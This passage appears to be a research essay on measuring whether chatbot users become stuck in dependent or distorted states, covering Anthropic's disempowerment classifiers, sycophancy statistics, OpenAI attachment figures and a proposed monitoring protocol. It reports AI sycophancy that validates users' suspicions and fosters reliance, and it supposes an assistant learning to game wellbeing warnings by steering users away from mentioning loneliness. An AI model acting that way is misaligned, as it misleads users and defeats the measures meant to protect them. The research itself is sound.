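The instructions for this scale exclude conversations in which Claude only validates judgements the user already holds. That is reasonable for a single conversation, but it is a serious gap when looking for absorbing states, because the classifier can miss people who have already adopted a judgement they formed by relying on Claude. Suppose a woman spends the spring asking Claude whether her husband is selfish, gradually accepts that he is, and by autumn states it as her own view. The classifier could flag the spring conversations, but it would not flag the autumn ones if Claude only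 agreed with her.

### Rating conversations that nobody reads

To protect privacy, only language models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as requests for code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 of the 1,499,397 conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these on all seven scales and wrote short descriptions of what happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group for the researchers.

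To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 English-language conversations on the same seven scales, for 350 ratings in all. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is easy to reach, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would reach it on every conversation that was not severe. With only one human rater, the test also can't measure how often people would disagree.

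Small rating errors affect the severe category most. Moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe, so if Opus wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. The first filter, in contrast, lowers the counts. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

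### Rates, topics and the trend over time

The severe rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the other rates are calculated from the number of conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated moderate or severe.

| Measure | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 |
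| Action distortion potential | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 300 | 1 in 48 |
| Attachment | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 360 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 390 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 2,800 |

Mild distortion potential was more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations for each kind. Action distortion was the rarest of the three at the severe level but the most common once moderate cases were included. Severe cases are probably so rare because the rating requires someone to hand over many decisions in different parts of their life, which few people do in one conversation.

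Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which featured in roughly 40% of all conversations. Each of the four amplifying factors was associated with higher rates of distortion potential.

Claude agreed too readily with users' suspicions, especially about other people's thoughts or feelings, more often than it invented falsehoods, which was rare. Users almost always asked for the moral verdicts they received and seldom disputed them. Conversations with reality distortion potential usually escalated, while most of those about values or actions stayed at the same level.

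Some transcripts also contain evidence of second-order preferences. In one group of conversations, users described Claude as their only emotional outlet. About half of them called this a problem but carried on, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. However, Sharma and colleagues warn that the summaries of such groups did not always match the conversations.

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found these signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, for action distortion in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. These rates are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude, and a person whose values have changed may feel no regret.

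To study changes over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise continued for months, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift towards high-risk topics isn't the whole explanation either, because rates also rose within those topics.

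Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or, as models made fewer basic mistakes, people may have sent fewer complaints about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any single cause. If the rise is real, it could mean that more people are starting to have such conversations or that the same people are having them for longer.

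### Why satisfaction is a poor signal

Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of the rated conversations. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. It was substantially lower for conversations with signs of actual value judgement or action distortion, but remained above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

Anthropic describes this as a reversal, in which people like such conversations at the time but rate them poorly once they seem to have acted on them. The definitions explain at least part of the drop. The classifier for action distortion counted only users who regretted what they had done and connected it to Claude's influence, so the low ratings come from people selected for their regret. It excluded, for example, someone who sent a message Claude had drafted and was pleased with the result. The result for value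 judgements is even weaker, because the researchers could not find any genuine examples on which to test that classifier.

Users did not have to express regret to be counted as showing signs of reality distortion, and most users who showed these signs still held the false belief. We would expect people who lack insight to give high ratings, as these users did. Ratings fall when users recognise that something has gone wrong, so they are least useful for finding people who can no longer recognise it. A company that maximised ratings would also be pursuing something close to Carroll and colleagues' real-time reward objective, which scores influencing Bob highly because he comes to approve of it.

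It is less clear how much ordinary training encourages distortion. Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 360 conversations in which a reply could easily take over the user's judgement. They generated up to 32 replies to each and selected the one that an Anthropic preference model scored highest. Selecting replies this way did not substantially change the share that were disempowering.

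Some of the labels in this test are debatable. In one example, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten by early afternoon asks Claude to decide what they should do next. The study counts a reply that tells them to stop work and eat as disempowering, but it accepts another that gives much the same advice and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first reply higher, and many tired, hungry people would prefer it too. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings may partly reflect a robust human desire to defer.

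### From conversations to people

The study cannot show how many people are affected, because it does not link conversations by the same user. Suppose every user talks to Claude once a day. If severe reality distortion potential occurred at random in 1 of every 1,300 conversations, about a quarter of users would encounter it at least once a year. But the overall rate would be the same if it occurred in half of the conversations of 1 user in 650 and in no other conversations. The first pattern would mean that Claude occasionally gives almost anyone a bad answer, while the second might include people who are stuck in an absorbing state.

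The study also does not track whether users recover from distorted beliefs or values. A user who stops having conversations that the classifier flags may have recovered, moved to another chatbot or become so sure of a belief that they no longer ask about it.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes slightly closer to counting people. It filtered a million conversations from March and April 2026 for unique users, which left about 639,000. In about 6% of these, the user asked what they should do in their personal life. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. However, the sample includes each person only once, and Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

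Sharma and colleagues' instructions generally treat a user's disagreement with Claude as a sign of independent judgement, which lowers the distortion severity rating. The guidance study's results cast doubt on this assumption, because Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% of those where they did not. Some users may therefore argue until Claude confirms what they already believe, and get a lower distortion rating because they argued.

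Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to train its next models. Claude Opus 4.7 was about half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6 in tests where the models continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Less sycophantic replies may make it harder for people to enter a distorted state, but the tests did not measure whether they help people who are already in one.

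### OpenAI's figures and tracking across conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looks for signs such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

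The two attachment figures show how much the rate depends on whether users or messages are counted. If attached users sent an average number of messages, about a fifth of their messages would show the attachment (0.03% of messages divided by 0.15% of users). If they sent five times as many, only 4% would. Someone who read a few of their messages could easily miss it. OpenAI's rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, which are shares of conversations and use different definitions.

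OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a newer total of more than 900 million weekly users, but no new prevalence estimates. If the share of users with heightened attachment had not changed, that would be about 1.35 million people. Personal advice may also be more common on ChatGPT than on Claude. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, describes a document that an OpenAI employee gave to The New York Times. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other interpersonal problems.

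OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to respond to signs of emotional reliance by encouraging contact with other people. It estimates that an October 2025 update led to about 80% fewer replies that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance. OpenAI did not report whether emotionally reliant users became less reliant or spent more time with friends.

OpenAI has since begun to carry some information from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious danger. In difficult test cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries do not cover emotional reliance, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. That protects privacy, but notes that expire would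 do little to help detect a change in someone's values over several years.

Providers can also follow users for research. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. It also ran automated classifiers on more than three million conversations without anyone reading them. Running such classifiers every month on the same people's conversations would show who stayed flagged.

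If OpenAI also published the share of regular users who show heightened attachment in at least one week of a 13-week period, that single figure would help show how long attachment lasts. The share would be about 0.15% if the same people were attached every week, and close to 2% if a completely different group were attached each week. False alarms would raise the share because they would tend to affect different people each week, so a figure near 0.15% would be strong evidence that attachment usually lasts for months.

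## Signals an assistant could monitor, compared across the cases

A company that followed the same users for years would still have to decide which signals to look for. The nine cases suggest different ones, because people stayed for different reasons and left in different ways.

| Case | What persisted | Did people want to leave? | What came before exit | Most informative measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
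| Addiction | Dependence, with half of people remitting within 5 to 26 years, depending on the drug | Most smokers did | An attempt to quit, often for family, money or legal reasons | Surveys of the general population |
| Religious movements | Membership, for 4% of workshop guests after two years | Committed members mostly did not | Outside contact, a competing relationship or disappointment with leaders | Following everyone who attended a workshop |
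| Video and news feeds | The accounts people followed, and some opinions | Unknown | Unknown | Switching the algorithm on or off at random |
| Mathematical models | Influenced preferences, for as long as the policy sustained them | Not once influenced | A change of policy | Simulating another policy |
| ChatGPT logs | Possibly a narrower range of topics | Unknown | Unknown | Records of the same users over time |
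| Chatbot trials | Some moral judgements, for two weeks | Mostly unknown | Unknown, because the trials ended | Random assignment with a later follow-up |
| Stopping use | Heavy use, sometimes after several attempts to quit | Many did | New relationships, hobbies or stricter rules | A paid break, then logged use |
| Delusional spirals | False beliefs, sometimes even without the chatbot | Rarely, while they held the belief | A news story, a second chatbot or unanswered letters | Relatives' accounts alongside users' own |
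| Claude classifiers | Unknown, because the study did not link a user's conversations | Some called their reliance a problem | Unknown | A separate model's ratings of whole conversations |

Many of the known exits followed events elsewhere in the person's life, which a chatbot has little information about. The better measures came from following people from before they entered the state or from changing their circumstances at random, and a monitor that only reads conversations does neither.

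### Signals in the conversation

A monitor needs the dates of a user's messages as well as their content. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who raises mental health problems ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens in a single conversation, but may point to something more serious if it is spread over ten weekly conversations. However, language models are often poor at tracking how much time has passed.

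Narrowing of topics and sources is the easiest change for an assistant to measure. Members of Heaven's Gate stopped considering outside ideas long before they died. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) lists attention that narrows around the chatbot among the harms that can develop without a single unsafe reply. But Copilot users also raised fewer subjects over the months, perhaps because they had learned what the tool was good for, and a new job or a dissertation could have the same effect. An assistant sees the topics a user brings to it but not what they read or discuss elsewhere. It might be more useful to count how often someone facing a decision mentions having asked anyone else about it.

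A person's response to counter-evidence bears more directly on whether they could change their mind. Morrin suggests asking people after a short conversation how certain they are and whether they would consider evidence against their view. A firm answer may only mean that the person is right. If someone is 99% sure and then hears evidence that is twice as likely if they are wrong as if they are right, they should still be about 98% sure. It helps to ask beforehand what would change their mind, and then see whether it does.

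An assistant can observe these responses, but after a long conversation it may judge them poorly. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) notes that delusions associated with AI often develop over hundreds or thousands of exchanges. Mitchell and colleagues cite the paper as confirming that accumulated conversation alone can lead a model to give delusional replies. A model that took no part in the conversation should therefore judge the responses instead.

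Checking for conflicts with goals the user stated earlier is the closest an assistant can come to consulting the person's former self. If someone said in January that they wanted to finish a degree and see more of their sister, an assistant with a memory can notice in September that they have done neither. Researchers studying motivational interviewing, a counselling method, label clients' statements as "change talk" or "sustain talk", and Morrin recommends labelling chatbot conversations similarly. A decline in change talk would be especially interesting. If a user often said they should cut down, and now uses the chatbot just as much but no longer says so, they may have gone from being unable to leave to not wanting to.

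Users may also have thought about their use and decided that it is fine. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people's goals change over months for ordinary reasons, such as growing older or a change in surroundings. Many users will never have told the assistant their goals.

### Signals from use and from breaks

In the four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots, 23% of participants showed rising signs of wanting while their liking fell. An assistant can track how often someone returns, and whether they come back ten minutes after saying goodnight. It cannot observe how much they like the conversations, and thumbs-up ratings are a poor measure of this. People also use some things more while enjoying them less, such as accounting software before a tax deadline. Morrin suggests asking people at the end of a conversation how strong their urge to continue is. Comparing their answers with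 what they do next would help identify people who underestimate their urges.

A break can reveal more because it changes the person's situation. In the two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues, a break reduced loneliness, but 84% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, so the result may not apply to people who treat a chatbot as a companion.

The clearest result is still a lasting decision to use the chatbot less. Distress during a break and a quick return afterwards are less clear, because contented users may show both. A company can see a gap in someone's use, but it cannot tell whether the person took a deliberate break, went on holiday or spent a month using a competitor's chatbot.

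### Signals from the rest of the user's life

Relatives and friends often described people in delusional spirals as isolated, and outside relationships helped people leave both religious movements and Character.AI. Chatbots may weaken these relationships directly. Mitchell and colleagues cite a three-week trial by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which sycophantic AI made human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying. But people also lose touch with friends when they move or have a baby, and depression could cause both isolation and heavy chatbot use.

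An assistant gets only hints of isolation, such as the names a user mentions and the hours they write. A phone records much more. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a review of research using such records, describes a study of schizophrenia in which unusual patterns of movement, communication and sleep predicted relapse up to 72 hours ahead.

The cost of leaving a chatbot can rise without the user noticing, as the chatbot accumulates memories of them and they lose other options. Researchers can measure this cost in money, as they did when they asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The cost also rises when the product improves. Suppose a user would want $50 to go a month without a chatbot, and a year later would want $200, but only $80 if they could take its memories to a competitor. Then $120 of the price comes from the risk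 of losing those memories, and the company could remove that part by letting users export them. A provider knows how much it stores and how difficult it has made cancelling, but not what alternatives the user still has.

Other people sometimes notice problems that neither the user nor the assistant can see. In accounts of delusional spirals, relatives and friends mentioned a loss of insight far more often than users did. Morrin adds that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least, and their transcripts may look unremarkable. But relatives can be sincere and wrong, as many parents were when they thought the Unification Church had trapped their children for good. A controlling partner might also report a problem to isolate someone further. An assistant normally has no contact with these people, so it could learn what they think only if the user had chosen someone for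 it to ask.

### Early-warning signals before a sudden change

Scientists have also looked for signs that might precede a sudden change in almost any complex system, from lakes to financial markets. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed this work. An attractor is a state that a system returns to after small disturbances, as a ball in a deep bowl quickly rolls back after a small push. If the bowl becomes shallower, the ball returns more slowly, and eventually a small push sends it over the rim into another bowl.

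A simple equation shows what to measure. If y_n is how far something is from its usual level at step n, then

y_(n+1) = a·y_n + σε_n

Here a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step, ε_n is a random shock with a standard deviation of 1, and σ sets the size of the shocks. The autocorrelation, or how closely each measurement resembles the one before, is a, and the variance is σ²/(1 − a²).

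Suppose y is someone's daily mood. If half the effect of a bad day remains the next day, a is 0.5 and the variance is 1.33σ². If 90% remains, a is 0.9 and the variance is 5.26σ². The effect then takes about six and a half days to fade by half, instead of one, and the standard deviation doubles even though the shocks are no larger. Slower recovery, rising autocorrelation and rising variance are therefore three signs of the same loss of stability. Some systems also flicker between two states before settling in one. For example, a chatbot user might doubt a grand theory on Monday and believe it again by Wednesday.

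None of these signs proves that a change will be irreversible. Scheffer and colleagues explain that slower recovery can also appear, less strongly, before a threshold with no trap beyond it. A sudden change may also come without warning, for instance if an extreme event causes it. Even an attractor that holds people firmly isn't absorbing if a large enough push can get them out.

A monitor that starts late would also find nothing unusual, because once a person has settled into a new state, their mood or beliefs should again recover quickly from disturbances. In someone who is already stuck, instability might even be a good sign. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* describes depression as a stable phase that can hold people, and notes that its stability may decrease over time, which makes it easier to escape.

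### How the signals performed in depression

An early success involved one man with a history of depression who rated his moods several times a day for almost eight months. According to *Anticipating the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down*, his moods showed signs of slower recovery before he relapsed.

Larger studies had disappointing results. *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology* (Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that tracked people's moods for weeks or months. The table shows how well rising autocorrelation predicted large changes in symptoms. Sensitivity is the share of people with a change who showed the signal beforehand, and specificity is the share of people without a change who did not show it.

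| Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 122 young adults at risk of mental illness | 24–30% | 70–76% |
| 20 adults with bipolar disorder (changes towards depression or mania) | 25–36% | 75–84% |
| 43 adults in remission from depression | 37–42% | 78–94% |
| 41 adults with depression | 44% | 73% |

The signal was useless for the young adults, because 24% to 30% of those who did not change also showed it. Another study, using a different statistical method, found it in none of the 22 people whose depression returned. *Anticipating transitions in mental health in at-risk youth* (Schreuder, Wigman and colleagues, 2021) searched for signals in 36 negative moods and found them in 59% of people whose mental health dropped suddenly and 47% of those whose did not. If one person in ten were heading for such a drop, finding a signal in someone would raise their estimated risk from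 10% to only 12%.

Real monitoring would probably do worse. In all the studies Helmich and colleagues reviewed, the researchers looked for signals after finding out who had changed. A live monitor has to test everyone repeatedly, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Dablander, Pichler and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipating critical transitions in psychological systems using early warning signals*, also found that the signals are very sensitive to noise and that whether they occur depends strongly on the system.

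A simpler method, which learns a person's usual range and raises an alarm when they move outside it, has done better. *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) describes this method for daily ratings of negative mood. The monitor converts each new rating into z, the number of standard deviations above the person's baseline average. It then updates a running score, E, which is 0.9 times yesterday's score plus 0.1 times today's z. The alarm sounds when E exceeds 2.4 × √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.55.

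If a person's mood worsened by exactly one standard deviation and stayed there, the alarm would sound on the eighth day. If nothing changed, a false alarm would occur after 370 ratings on average, or about once a year. A company that monitored a million stable users every day would get about 2,700 false alarms a day.

*Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* (Smit and Snippe, 2023) applied this method to 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. Participants rated their restlessness and other feelings five times a day for four months. The method detected a rise in restlessness in 68.3% of those whose symptoms returned, compared with 26.3% of the others. Some false alarms come from ordinary bad days. In simulations, adjusting for weekends and unpleasant events made true warnings arrive up to 16 days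 earlier without increasing false alarms.

An assistant could apply the same method to hours of use, late-night messages or a user's certainty about a belief, but the baseline has to come from before the change. If the company took it from a user's second year, the monitor would treat a state the user was already stuck in as normal. If the company updated the baseline every month, a slow drift might never trigger an alarm.

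### How often a monitor would be wrong

Even a much better test would mostly flag the wrong people, because the state it is meant to detect is probably rare. Suppose 1 user in 2,000 is in that state, or 500 per million, which is close to OpenAI's estimate of how many weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose also that the first test has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and that everyone it flags takes a second, independent test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

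| People remaining, per million users | In the state | Not in the state | Share who are in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 500 | 999,500 | 0.05% |
| Flagged by the first test | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| Flagged by both tests | 380 | 500 | 43% |

The last column gives the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who are in the state) at each stage. A second test raises this share from 4.5% to about 43%, but 120 of the 500 people in the state then go undetected.

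The second test helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Tests based on hours of use and on emotional language might both wrongly flag a novelist for writing a long romance with a chatbot. If the second test wrongly flagged half of the first test's false positives instead of a twentieth, the positive predictive value would be only 7%. A relative's report or a break from using the assistant is therefore a better second test than another classifier that reads the same conversations.

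Repeated testing produces more false alarms. If the first test ran every week and its errors were independent, it would flag 41% of unaffected users at least once in a year. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more people who need help.

These accuracy figures are also optimistic. If the first test were only as accurate as Smit and Snippe's results, only about 1 in 770 flagged users would be in the state. The method suited their participants because people who have recently come off antidepressants often relapse. If half of such a group relapsed, 72% of alarms would be correct. A monitor would also work better among users at higher risk, such as those who have asked for help with cutting down. If 1 in 50 of them were in the state, 66% of the first test's alarms would be correct, even without a second test. But people who no longer want to leave are unlikely to ask for such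 help.

Overall accuracy would hide all these problems, since a monitor that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.95% of users. Similarly, *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder* reports that predicting no change in weekly depression scores did better than more sophisticated forecasting methods. A monitor should have to do better than a forecast of no change.

Nobody can yet measure the sensitivity of such a test either, because that would require a group of people already known to be in an absorbing state. The best available substitute is a group who have stayed in the same state through several breaks from the chatbot and changes to it.

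### A protocol based on the cases

A company or research group could combine the most useful measures from the nine cases, with users who agreed to take part.

1. Record goals early. Ask new users what they want from the assistant, how much they would like to use it, whom they normally ask for advice and what would make them stop. People settle into habits within a few sessions, so this should happen in the first week.
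2. Ask the same questions every month or two, along with ratings of wanting, liking and certainty. Compare the answers with dated records of use.
3. Offer paid breaks of about two weeks at random times, and measure what people choose to do in the month afterwards.
4. Change the assistant's behaviour for a random half of users. For example, it could flatter them less, start each conversation without memories of earlier ones or suggest asking other people.
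5. Ask someone the user chose at the start to answer matching questions about them at the same times.

The fourth step can show whether the assistant is keeping people stuck. Suppose 1% of stuck users leave each month with the normal assistant and 3% with the changed one. With 200 stuck users in each group, about 12 and 33 would leave within six months, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. If nobody left one of the groups, the rule of three would put its exit rate below 0.25% a month, based on 1,200 person-months. The two tests above would find 380 stuck users in a million, so a large company could run this trial but a university probably could not. More than half of the people flagged would not be stuck, which would make the results harder to interpret.

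The protocol borrows from two kinds of research that Mitchell and colleagues compare. Randomised trials can show what caused a change, but they usually last only weeks, lose participants and may alter how people behave. Studies of natural use can follow more people for longer, but they cannot show causes, and companies hold most of the data. Mitchell and colleagues also discuss simulated users, which let researchers study harmful conversations without exposing anyone to them. These simulations become less realistic over long periods and cannot reveal risks absent from the model's training data, so they are a poor way to discover whether real people get stuck.

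Morrin reports that newer safety tests often use conversations of five turns, whereas harmful spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges. Morrin proposes that clinicians collect reports of suspected cases, invite patients to donate transcripts and, ideally, link the transcripts to health records, so researchers can see how common these spirals are and what happens to people afterwards.

Psychologists have already followed people on a useful scale. Universiteit Leiden's *Machine-learning competition on forecasting depression in young adults* (2026) announces that a research team has followed around 1,750 people for two years and invited others to predict from the data who would become depressed. A similar open competition could test whether any measure of chatbot use gives better forecasts than assuming that nothing will change.

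### Objections to monitoring

This protocol would create records as sensitive as medical notes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest protections such as federated logging, which keeps raw data on users' own devices, and local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves the device. These methods can help a company estimate how common a state is, but they hide the individuals a monitor needs to identify. One answer is to run the monitor on the user's device and show the results only to them. Mitchell and colleagues also favour dynamic consent, which lets people change their permissions over time. Someone who no longer wants to leave a state may well withdraw permission. The company should respect that, even though the monitor will then miss some of the people it was meant to find.

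A more basic worry is paternalism, because someone who once hoped to write a novel and now prefers spending every evening with a chatbot may be right about what is good for them. The error rates are a strong reason not to restrict people automatically. If a company limited the account of everyone the first test flagged, it would restrict 21 people who were not in the state for every one who was. It could instead show users what they wrote in their first week and ask whether they still agree, which would take most of them a few seconds. Morrin warns that frequent interruptions can seem intrusive and drive users away, and that ending a conversation abruptly may do harm. In psychotherapy, premature or imposed endings are associated with worse outcomes.

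A provider also has a conflict of interest if it earns more when people use its assistant more. It could define dependence so narrowly that almost nobody qualified, or use people's answers about their urges to make the product harder to stop using. Fear of lawsuits could instead lead it to restrict anyone who sounded strange. Outside researchers could reduce these risks by holding the data, setting the thresholds before they see any results, and publishing exit rates. They would still need the provider's help to randomize changes to the assistant, much as Barker needed the Unification Church to give her access.

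Monitoring may change the people being monitored. A user who is asked every month how often they see friends might start calling them. Helmich and colleagues note that repeatedly rating one's own feelings can increase self-awareness and change how people use the rating scale. A study could measure these effects by leaving a randomly chosen group without questions until the end.

The risk is greater if companies train assistants on the results, as Mitchell and colleagues propose. Good long-term measures could teach an assistant to support users' well-being, which ratings of single replies may fail to do. But an assistant rewarded for fewer warnings might learn to steer users away from mentioning loneliness, which would stop the warnings without reducing the loneliness. Rewarding it for keeping users to the goals they stated in their first week would reward lock-in. It would be safer to keep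 the monitor's results out of training and let users revise their goals at any time, while saving dated copies of earlier versions. Users and other reviewers could then see when each goal changed and what the assistant had been telling the user at the time.
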